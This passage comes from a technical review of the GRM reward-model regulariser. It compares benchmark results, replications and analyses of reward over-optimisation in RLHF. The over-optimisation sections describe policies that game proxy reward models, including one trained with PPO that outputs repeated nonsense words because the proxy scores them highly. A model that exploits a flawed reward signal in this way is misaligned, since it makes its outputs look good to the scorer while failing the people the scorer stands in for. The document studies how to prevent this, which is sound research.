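The clearest evidence on GRM's accuracy comes from experiments in which Yang and colleagues trained the baselines themselves, using the same backbones and preference pairs as for GRM. They trained Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on either 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and held out 8,000 pairs for the in-distribution test. They tested out-of-distribution accuracy on HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench.

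### Gemma 2B on three test sets

Apart from ordinary fine-tuning and the frozen backbone, GRM had three rivals. One adds a margin to the loss, as Llama 2's developers did, and takes its size from the quality scores that come with Unified-Feedback. Another is an ensemble, which averages the scores of three ordinary reward models trained from different random seeds and so triples the cost of both training and scoring. The last is label smoothing, which treats a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels as if they were wrong. With $\Delta$ for the chosen score minus the rejected one, its usual form is

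$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\Delta.$$

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The smoothed loss reaches its minimum at a margin of about 2.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value used here, so the model gains nothing from being more confident than that. (The formula that Yang and colleagues print reduces to 0.8 times the ordinary loss, which is presumably a misprint.)

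The table gives accuracy in per cent for Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback (UF), HHH-Alignment (HHH) and MT-Bench (MT).

| Method | UF, 400K pairs | HHH, 400K | MT, 400K | UF, 40K pairs | HHH, 40K | MT, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
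| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM, DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO without a reference model | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The SFT version of GRM is more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all three test sets. With 400,000 training pairs, it gains 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it gains 2.7, 8.4 and 3.9 points respectively. GRM trained on 40,000 pairs is also more accurate on both out-of-distribution sets (HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench) than an ordinary model trained on 400,000, and only 0.6 points less accurate on Unified-Feedback, the in-distribution set.

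Yang and colleagues stress that GRM's advantage grows when data are scarce. It does grow as the training set shrinks from 400,000 to 40,000 pairs, but it doesn't keep growing down to 8,000 pairs, where GRM gained 2.9, 6.8 and 2.1 points. The feature-distortion argument suggests that the out-of-distribution benefit should be largest at 8,000 pairs, although fewer pairs also mean fewer updates to the backbone.

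Of the alternatives, the ensemble performs closest to GRM. With 400,000 training pairs, the two are about equally accurate, though GRM needs far less compute. The ensemble has the best score on MT-Bench, and GRM's three-point lead over it on HHH-Alignment amounts to six or seven comparisons. With 40,000 pairs, the SFT version of GRM is clearly ahead of the ensemble. The DPO version is not clearly ahead, and it scores slightly lower than the ensemble on HHH-Alignment.

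### Sampling error on HHH-Alignment

GRM's largest gains are on HHH-Alignment, which has only about 220 comparisons. The 8.4-point gain with 40,000 training pairs amounts to about 18 more comparisons judged correctly, and the 6.4-point gain with 400,000 pairs amounts to about 14.

If the two models made their errors independently, the standard error of the difference would be about four points, and the gains would be 2.0 and 1.6 standard errors. But both models judge the same comparisons, so many of their errors coincide. For paired results the standard error is

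$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $g$ is the gain as a fraction, and $d$ is the share of comparisons on which exactly one of the two models is right. Yang and colleagues don't report $d$. If it were a fifth, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and the gains would be 2.8 and 2.1 standard errors. The gain with 40,000 pairs is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A 95% interval would run from about 2.5 points to 14.

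Unified-Feedback has 8,000 test pairs, so under the same assumption the standard error is smaller, at about half a point. Sampling error therefore can't explain the 2.7-point gain with 40,000 training pairs, while the 1.1-point gain with 400,000 is just over two standard errors.

These calculations leave out variation between training runs, because the tables give one figure per method and no spread across seeds. The ensemble used three ordinary reward models with different seeds. Their separate scores would have shown how much the baseline varies, but the tables give only the combined score.

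### RewardBench with and without reasoning

RewardBench averages four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The reasoning scores in these experiments are erratic. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning scores 57.9 on reasoning, adding a margin lowers that to 43.6, and label smoothing raises it to 79.7. With Gemma 2B and the same data, two versions of GRM with linear heads score 51.2 and 77.0. The formatting differences in the maths pairs could be one cause, because a model that favours one format could gain or lose on many pairs at once.

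The table therefore gives each model's published RewardBench average, followed in brackets by the mean of the other three sections, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Gemma 2B, 400K | Gemma 2B, 40K | Mistral 7B, 400K | Mistral 7B, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.2 (69.1) | 64.5 (64.3) | 76.3 (78.6) | 68.2 (71.7) |
| Margin | 70.2 (69.4) | 66.1 (63.8) | 74.5 (77.7) | 62.8 (69.2) |
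| Label smoothing | 70.6 (68.3) | 61.1 (61.5) | 76.3 (77.6) | 72.1 (69.6) |
| Ensemble of three | 71.0 (70.9) | 65.2 (64.4) | 76.6 (77.8) | 69.3 (70.8) |
| GRM, linear head, DPO without reference | 70.2 (70.7) | 61.7 (65.2) | 78.3 (79.2) | 77.8 (77.5) |
| GRM, linear head, SFT | 71.5 (72.2) | 69.5 (67.0) | 79.5 (79.6) | 78.3 (76.9) |
| GRM, default head, DPO without reference | 70.2 (71.5) | 66.6 (68.3) | 78.0 (79.2) | 78.6 (78.1) |
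| GRM, default head, SFT | 70.8 (72.6) | 66.8 (68.5) | 77.6 (79.7) | 78.4 (78.3) |

The most striking published gain is on Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs, where GRM with a linear head and the SFT loss raises the average from 68.2 to 78.3. The reasoning section accounts for about six of those ten points, and label smoothing raises the reasoning score nearly as much without any text-generation loss. The mean gain on the other three sections is 5.2 points, which is still large. With 400,000 pairs, the published average rises from 76.3 to 79.5, but the mean of those three sections rises by only one point.

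For Gemma 2B with 400,000 pairs, the published gains are small. The default GRM scores 70.8, just below the ensemble, and label smoothing scores higher than both GRM versions that use the DPO loss. With 40,000 pairs, one version of GRM scores 61.7, lower than ordinary fine-tuning at 64.5.

That failure comes entirely from the reasoning section. Without that section, all 16 GRM results are better than ordinary fine-tuning, and 15 are better than every baseline. GRM's advantage is therefore more consistent than the published averages suggest, though often smaller. The linear head's lead over the default head also disappears, so it depended on reasoning too. Removing a section after seeing the results is questionable, so these averages serve only as a check on the published ones.

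On the hard chat pairs, where a tempting answer is wrong, every Gemma 2B model gets fewer than half right, including every GRM. The best score is 42.1%, from the default GRM with 400,000 training pairs, compared with 38.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### The 8-billion-parameter model

Yang and colleagues compare their 8-billion-parameter GRM, which scored 87.0 on RewardBench, with another group's ordinary reward model, FsfairX, which scored 84.7. In 2024, GRM also scored higher than a 34-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4 used as a judge (85.9), but GPT-4 did much better on hard chat (74.3 against 67.8).

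The reasoning section again accounts for most of the difference, with GRM scoring 92.3 and FsfairX 86.4. GRM also leads by 2.7 points on hard chat and 1.6 on safety, but trails by 0.8 on ordinary chat. The mean of these last three sections is 85.3 for GRM and 84.1 for FsfairX.

It isn't clear how much of the 2.3-point gain comes from the text-generation loss. Yang and colleagues say that GRM and FsfairX share a base model and training data, but they don't say that the learning rate, batch size or input length match. They didn't train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with their own recipe, which would have settled the question. GRM also has a larger reward head, which may account for some of the gain.

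RewardBench scores can also change for reasons unrelated to training. Starling-RM-34B scores 84.0 in one of the paper's tables and 82.7 in another. If its weights didn't change, the 1.3-point difference must come from the benchmark or how it was run. That difference is more than half as large as GRM's gain over FsfairX.

By 2025, other reward models of similar size had overtaken GRM on RewardBench. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects scores for released models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench's easy pairs have a detailed correct answer and a short incorrect one, its normal pairs match the two answers in style, and its hard pairs have a short correct answer and a detailed incorrect one.

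| Released model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, Llama 3 8B | 87.0 | 83.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 68.2 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 90.9 | 89.9 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 69.3 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 50.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 92.0 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter GRM trails Skywork's model by six points on RewardBench but by only two on RM-Bench. Both GRM models score below chance on the hard pairs, so they still tend to score the longer, more elaborate answer higher when it's wrong. The 3-billion-parameter GRM has the widest gap between easy and hard pairs of any model in the table, at 46 points. Training on text hasn't removed the preference for elaborate style. If labellers often chose elaborate answers, this is unsurprising, because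 training the backbone to predict those answers does not discourage the preference.

The smaller GRM does better than the larger one on both benchmarks. The smaller model's full name ends in "rewardmodel-ft", which suggests a further round of fine-tuning, so its training data may explain the difference. None of these rows has a matching reward model trained without the text-generation loss, so they can't show how much the loss contributed.

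### Retraining GRM elsewhere

Papers that list GRM as a baseline often add no new evidence about it. *APLOT* (2025), for example, proposes a different loss and cites its baseline results from Yang and colleagues. Its table for 40,000 training pairs also appears to contain a copying error, because the RewardBench scores in the row for GRM's DPO version are those of the SFT version trained on 400,000. Developers of other regularisers also compare their methods with GRM. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, for instance, claims to beat GRM at several data sizes. Such comparisons show how GRM ranks against a rival but not whether it beats ordinary training.

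#### A failed replication

Zhang and colleagues retrained GRM on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, setting the weight of the text-generation loss to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. GRM scored between about 45 and 65 on RewardBench, below ordinary fine-tuning at every weight. They suggest that predicting text conflicts with scoring responses and makes training unstable.

Three of the four weights are 0.1 or higher, and Yang and colleagues had already found 0.1 too high, so the results at those weights are weak evidence about GRM as they recommend using it. In GRM's formula, a weight of 1 would remove the Bradley-Terry loss and a weight of 10 would reverse its sign, so Zhang and colleagues presumably mean the ratio of the text loss to the reward loss. If so, 0.01 is almost exactly GRM's default, and the two papers' results conflict directly at that weight. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 2.3 points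 for the default GRM on Gemma 2B, while Zhang and colleagues report a drop.

The disagreement could come from the training settings. Zhang and colleagues say their implementation strictly follows the original, but they list a learning rate half as large. If one implementation sums the text loss over tokens and the other averages it, the loss's real weight would differ by far more than that. The result could also be due to chance, since it rests on one chart with no repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which is a reason for some caution, but a developer who tries GRM could run into the same trouble.

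Their own method, SMORM, keeps the idea of a second task on shared hidden states but replaces text prediction with ratings. A second head $W$ learns to predict a vector $a$ of scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\lVert W h - a \rVert^2.$$

SMORM beat its ordinary baselines over most of the range of weights that harmed GRM's performance. On RewardBench with Gemma 2B, it scored 72.8 with 400,000 preference pairs and 71.0 with 40,000, compared with 71.5 and 69.5 for the best published GRM. Unlike GRM, it requires rated responses, either 240,000 rated by GPT models or 20,000 rated by people. Its lead on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues list SMORM at 77.4 and GRM at 75.1, but the published score for GRM's SFT version is 78.7, which would put GRM ahead.

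#### One gain and one loss

*GRAM* (2025) introduces a generative reward model that is not a version of GRM, despite the similar name. One of its baselines is GRM with the SFT loss, retrained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with two backbones. The generative reward model in the table takes both responses as input together and uses the language head to indicate which is better.

| Backbone | Method | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
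|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With GRM's SFT loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative reward model | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With GRM's SFT loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Generative reward model | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The SFT loss improves accuracy on all three sets with the larger backbone and lowers it on all three with the smaller one. *GRAM* concludes that the regulariser's effect depends on the model. This may be right, but there is only one run per backbone, and the paper's description of the baseline doesn't give the weight on the text loss. A weight that suited the larger backbone could have been too high for the smaller one. The smaller model's 2.7-point fall on Unified-Feedback is consistent with too much regularisation,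 since it shows a poorer fit even to familiar preferences.

The gain on the larger backbone may partly reflect a weak baseline. The 8-billion-parameter baseline scores 69.3 on Unified-Feedback, whereas Yang and colleagues got 72.1 from Gemma 2B with the same number of pairs. On RewardBench's ordinary chat section, the baseline scores 80.7, compared with 95.5 for their Gemma 2B model. The baseline trained for one pass in batches of 256, while their model trained for two passes in batches of 16, so the baseline had about a thirtieth as many updates. A text-generation loss may help an undertrained model for reasons unrelated to feature distortion.

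On both backbones, the plain generative reward model does better out of distribution than the regularised one, although it does worse on Unified-Feedback at 8 billion parameters. The generative model has no new output layer to distort the backbone, and it compares the two responses directly. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

*GRAM* adds a text-generation stage to this kind of model. The backbone first learns to generate both responses to a prompt without preference labels, using the loss $-\log \pi(y_a, y_b \mid x)$, and then learns which response people preferred. With this stage and label smoothing, the RewardBench scores rose to 85.1 and 83.6, and removing the stage from the full method led to a 3.9-point drop. GRAM uses text generation to prepare the hidden states before preference training, whereas GRM uses it during preference training to limit changes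 to them.

When the team adapted the model to summarisation with 5,000 labelled pairs, accuracy depended on the subject of the text. It was 56.5% without the text stage and 67.4% after training on 100,000 unlabelled response pairs that excluded summaries. Accuracy was 71.6% when general text included some summaries, and 74.7% when all the text came from summarisation. Most of the gain therefore didn't require text from the target task. Similarly, GRM got most of its benefit from web pages and books when preference data were plentiful.

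### Probing the hidden states

Accuracy on preference pairs tests the hidden states and the reward head together. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, test the hidden states alone. They freeze a reward model and train a linear classifier on its final hidden state $h$, with the loss

$$L = -\log \text{softmax}(hW)_k,$$

where $k$ is the correct label. Six classifiers predict a response's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the hidden state represents one of these properties in a form that a linear layer can read, that classifier will do well on new responses. An easy version of the benchmark has two labels per property and a hard version has three.

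A released GRM and FsfairX, both based on Llama 3 8B, scored almost the same on average. GRM averaged 76.1% on the easy version and 64.3% on the hard version, compared with 76.4% and 64.0% for FsfairX. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since each classifier had only about 1,000 test responses. On harmlessness, FsfairX was ahead in both versions, by 1.2 and 2.3 points.

The backbone itself, Llama 3 8B, scored 71.8% and 59.1% as a baseline. Huo and colleagues contrast such baselines with models trained on large amounts of preference data and conclude that reward training makes preferences easier to read from the hidden states. If so, ordinary reward training improved the backbone's features for these properties, which is a reminder that it doesn't only do damage. (Elsewhere they describe the baselines as already trained on preference data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.)

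This result is limited evidence against the idea that GRM's hidden states are generally richer. The GRM they probed is another "rewardmodel-ft" release, apparently not the 8-billion-parameter model from the original paper, and its training data may differ from FsfairX's. The classifiers also had about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled examples for each property and were tested on responses from the same sources, so the benchmark doesn't cover the unfamiliar text where feature distortion should matter most.

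How well probing predicts a reward model's usefulness is also uncertain. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and tuned a language model against each with PPO. For every property they probed, probing accuracy and the tuned model's win rate had a correlation above 0.8. But the reward models used two different backbones and five different amounts of training data, so a larger backbone or more data could have raised both measures. Probing the original 8-billion-parameter GRM and FsfairX on text unlike their training data would test GRM's rationale more directly, since those two models started from the same backbone and were trained on the same pairs.

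## Effects on over-optimisation

A reward model that ranks held-out pairs well can still lead a policy trained on its scores to produce poor responses. Yang and colleagues used the proxy and gold design to test whether this happens with GRM. They relabelled 20,000 examples from Unified-Feedback with a gold reward model, then trained proxies on the new labels with GRM and with each rival method. The proxies were built on Gemma 2B or Mistral 7B, and the policy was always the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B.

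### Choosing among 405 responses

For best-of-n, the policy answered 1,000 held-out prompts up to 405 times each. The proxy picked a response and the gold model scored it. At the largest $n$, the KL divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \log 405 - \frac{404}{405} \approx 6.0 - 1.0 = 5.0.$$

Yang and colleagues shifted the scores to start at zero, so a gold score of 1 means one point better than a single random sample on the gold model's scale.

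With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score reached about 1.5 for GRM and only 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. The ordinary model's gold score stopped improving at a KL of about 4, or roughly 150 samples, while its proxy score kept rising. GRM's gold and proxy scores both rose over the whole range. Adding a margin or using an ensemble also helped, but neither matched GRM.

Gao and colleagues' formula, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, gives a rough idea of how much of GRM's lead comes from protection against over-optimisation. In it, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at the start and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. A curve that peaks at 0.5 when $d = 2$ (a KL of 4) has $\alpha = 0.5$. Without over-optimisation ($\beta = 0$), that curve would reach $0.5 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 1.1$ at a KL of 5, still short of GRM's 1.5. So if the formula holds here, part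 of GRM's lead must come from ranking samples better, even when choosing among small numbers of them, where over-optimisation hardly matters.

Label smoothing did worse than the other baselines. Its gold score fell quickly while its proxy score rose, under both best-of-n and PPO. Label smoothing had raised a Mistral 7B reward model's RewardBench accuracy by about four points with 40,000 training pairs. That result came from different training data, but the contrast suggests that benchmark scores are a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

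### PPO and flipped labels

Yang and colleagues then used the same proxies to train the policy with PPO for one pass over the 20,000 training examples. Over-optimisation was more severe than with best-of-n. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose, whereas GRM's gold score rose along with its proxy score.

In a separate comparison without the gold model, GPT-4o judged the finished policies' answers to 100 test prompts, with each pair of answers shown in random order.

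| Backbone of the reward models | GRM's policy won | Tie | Ordinary model's policy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 6% | 21% |

Both margins are more than four standard errors from an even split, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain them. But the opposing policy had probably already over-optimised, and stopping its training earlier might have made it much harder to beat. GPT-4o didn't compare either policy with the original Gemma 2B, so these win rates don't measure how much PPO with GRM improved the model.

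In another experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the proxies' training labels at random, citing estimates that 20% to 30% of human preference labels are noisy. With the 2-billion-parameter proxies, most baselines over-optimised more than before. GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards, under either best-of-n or PPO.

Random flips are a fairly gentle kind of noise. If labellers would choose one response with probability $p$, then after the flips the dataset favours it with probability

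$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p.$$

This is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so with enough data a reward model would learn the same ranking, only with smaller margins. The flips do harm mainly because a model with limited data can memorise individual wrong labels. GRM seems to resist this, as did the information bottleneck in Miao and colleagues' experiment with the same share of flipped labels. But human mistakes are often systematic, such as a habit of choosing longer answers, and these results give no reason to think GRM would resist those.

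### When an ensemble agrees on nonsense

Ensembles are the most common alternative to GRM for reducing over-optimisation. In their optimisation experiments, Yang and colleagues combined the scores of three ordinary reward models by taking either the average or the minimum. The minimum is more cautious, since a response gets a high score only if all three models score it highly.

The minimum did relatively well under best-of-n, but Yang and colleagues give examples of it failing under PPO. When asked how to get a simple kite into the air, the policy trained on the minimum began "Sure, here" and then repeated "pulsa palab" endlessly. On a trivia question, it repeated a different pair of nonsense words. The policy trained on the average gave sensible advice about the kite. Best-of-n can choose only from what the starting policy writes, which almost never includes such strings, whereas PPO can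 make them common if they score well.

Taking the minimum score across several reward models fails when the models share a mistake. Suppose three models score a nonsense string 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, and a good answer 3.0, 3.6 and 4.5. The nonsense has a higher minimum and average, and its scores are closer together, so a penalty for disagreement would favour it even more. Models with the same backbone and training data that differ only in their seeds may well make the same mistakes on text unlike their training data.

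Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ensembles of four reward models, using either the minimum score or a penalty for disagreement between the models. Over-optimisation still occurred with both methods. They argue that ensembles correct overestimates on familiar text, but that the models can all overrate the same unfamiliar responses, which become more frequent as the policy trains.

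### Limits of the GRM experiments

The gold model is a Mistral 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the prompts for these experiments. The larger proxies started from a Mistral 7B model too. GRM's extra loss is meant to preserve the backbone's original features, so GRM might agree with the gold model partly because the two have similar features. The gap in gold scores was widest with the Mistral proxies, which is consistent with this. No human judged the policies, but GPT-4o also preferred GRM's policies when the reward models used Gemma, so similar features are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

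PPO also used the same 20,000 examples as reward training, so the reward model had already been trained on the prompts, though not on the policy's responses. A developer who trains a policy on prompts from a new domain would be using GRM in a harder setting.

More important for practice, Yang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. This makes over-optimisation easy to see, but most developers use a penalty, and it would probably have prevented the worst failures. Suppose the policy becomes nearly certain to write ten nonsense tokens, each of which the starting model considered a one-in-a-million choice. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, those tokens cost

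$$0.05 \times 10 \times \log(10^6) \approx 6.9$$

points of reward, a large sum when the gold scores in these experiments changed by only a point or two. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in most of its tests on policies of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning without any regularisation only modestly improved the starting policy. Ordinary reward models may therefore have done unusually badly in Yang and colleagues' setting, and GRM's lead could shrink once both methods have a well-chosen penalty.

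The runs were also short. Gao and colleagues checked their best-of-n formula at 60,000 samples, a KL of about 10, which is twice the KL that Yang and colleagues reached. GRM's gold score was still rising at a KL of 5, so it peaks at some higher KL that the data don't show. PPO stopped after one pass, and its 2-billion-parameter policy may be less able than a large one to find weaknesses in a reward model.

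Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic preference labels and label noise because human labelling cost too much, and that they had no computing budget for reward models above 10 billion parameters. They don't mention the missing KL penalty or the gold model's training data in their limitations section.

### Why accuracy isn't enough for training

GRM's higher accuracy should help best-of-n directly, because best-of-n uses only the responses' ranking. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one.

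The important quantity is the reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write to a given prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on that prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above this average and lowers the rest. If all the likely responses score nearly the same, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even when the tiny differences are in the right order.

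Suppose a policy gives a prompt's three possible answers equal probability, and A is better than B, which is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Its ranking is perfect and its variance is about 0.00007. Another scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, which puts B and C in the wrong order but gives a variance of 0.08. If each answer has its own logit, the first update for A is

$$\pi(A)\,\big(r(A) - \bar r\big),$$

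which is 0.003 with the accurate model and 0.12 with the inaccurate one. The second policy learns to write the best answer about 37 times faster at the start.

Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. This holds for both the true reward and the proxy. Scaling up every score would increase the variance, but it would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and it didn't change the results in their preliminary tests.

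They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold scorer. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also built an artificial reward model by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking perfect. The table shows three of the proxies, the gold scorer and its shrunken version. All have the same overall scale, so their variances are comparable.

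| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scorer | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scorer, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

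The shrunken gold scorer improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on a proxy could raise the gold score faster than training on the gold scorer itself. With more training, the gold scores of policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner and could fall. After one pass, the rise in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only six reward models (the five proxies and the shrunken gold scorer), but they agree with the theory.

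So accuracy protects against over-optimisation, while reward variance determines how quickly the policy improves. In many experiments, the more accurate reward model is also better for training, as with JRM's image editors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise reports less reward hacking with its strongest reward model. But benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide. The proxy in the table's third row was the most accurate of the trained proxies on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. RewardBench also consists of pre-written responses, so GRM's gains there may not carry over to what a particular policy writes.

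Razin and colleagues also trained several policies against four released reward models. Two were GRM models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9 and 88.4, and the others scored 74.5 and 65.4. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, and the most accurate one wasn't always the best. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise as much. The experiment tested GRM models independently, but neither had a counterpart trained without the text-generation loss. Yang and colleagues report no reward variances, so it is unknown whether GRM's loss raises or lowers them.

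The benefit of regularisation could also depend on the algorithm used to train the policy. GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that one wrongly extreme score distorts this calculation for the whole group. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are normalised to −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If a fourth response wrongly scores 5, the same three become −0.62, −0.58 and −0.53, and the fourth becomes 1.7. The policy then learns almost nothing about which of the three was best and moves strongly towards the wrongly scored response. A reward model with fewer extreme errors should therefore be particularly useful with GRPO, but Yang and colleagues tested only best-of-n and PPO.

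### A language head that flags unfamiliar text

GRM's language head has no use after training. Dai and colleagues keep theirs and use it to detect responses that the reward model is unlikely to score well. Their reward model, ScoreLM, has the same two heads as GRM and trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a standard SFT loss. The SFT loss teaches the language head which tokens tend to come next in the reward model's training data. If a response contains even one token to which the language head gives no probability, it counts as unsupported. (A softmax never gives exactly zero, so in practice a small cut-off has to take its place.)

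Dai and colleagues checked whether this identifies the right responses by pairing each response that policies wrote during reinforcement learning with the starting model's response to the same prompt. When the policy's response was supported, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs, about the same as on its ordinary test set. When the policy's response was unsupported, agreement fell to 58.1%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

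This is some of the most direct evidence for the out-of-distribution explanation of over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues proposed but didn't isolate. It isn't conclusive, because later in training the policy has also had more time to find responses that the proxy overrates, whether or not they are familiar. Response length could also contribute. If every token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses would count as unsupported, compared with 39% of 500-token responses.

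Their training method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), uses these flags to change PPO's value function, a separate network that predicts the finished response's reward from a partial response. BSPO trains this network to predict the worst possible value after any unsupported token. Suppose a response is on course for a reward of 2, and an unsupported token would raise the proxy score to 5. Ordinary PPO would reinforce that token. Under BSPO, the predicted value drops sharply after it, so the policy learns to avoid that token. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every departure from the starting policy, even towards responses that the preference data cover well.

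Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of BSPO keeps improving until it reaches the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens. The proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of supported pairs, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the policy exploiting the proxy's errors on familiar text.

The experiments used Alpaca 7B as the policy, proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and a gold model based on Llama 3 8B. BSPO's proxy and gold scores both rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes. BSPO also avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty could. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a synthetic gold model and assumed a well-trained reward model. They add that a prompt unlike the training data might have no supported response.

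BSPO's baselines are more informative about GRM than BSPO's own success. Every method in the comparison used a ScoreLM proxy, which was trained with a text-generation loss much like GRM's. Most of the baselines still over-optimised, including plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty and both ensembles, so the loss didn't prevent over-optimisation in that setting. It may have delayed it, but this can't be checked because no policy was trained against an ordinary reward model. The loss also didn't make ScoreLM noticeably more accurate than ordinary reward models on the test set. Small proxies, a larger policy or a different weight on the SFT loss could explain why these results are less favourable than Yang and colleagues'.

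*GRAM* also reports PPO experiments with a larger policy, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the baselines' gold scores began to fall early. One baseline, labelled "D-Regularization", appears to be the reward model with GRM's SFT loss. The policy trained with it had lower win rates (5.3% and 4.1%) than the policy trained with the plain generative reward model (6.8% and 5.8%). The two reward models differ in much more than the loss, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether the loss helped. Longer or larger tests comparing GRM with an ordinary reward model that has the same backbone and data are hard to find.

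### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

BSPO keeps the policy within the reward model's training distribution. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the reward model during reinforcement learning. Retraining the whole reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the paper's method, R2M, uses hidden states that the policy has already computed.

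1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the training code saves its last-layer hidden states.
2. The reward model's backbone reads each response and produces its usual final hidden state.
3. A small attention module combines this state with the policy's hidden states, and the reward head computes a score from the result. The policy's states count for more as training proceeds.
4. After the policy's update, the training code takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new preference pair.
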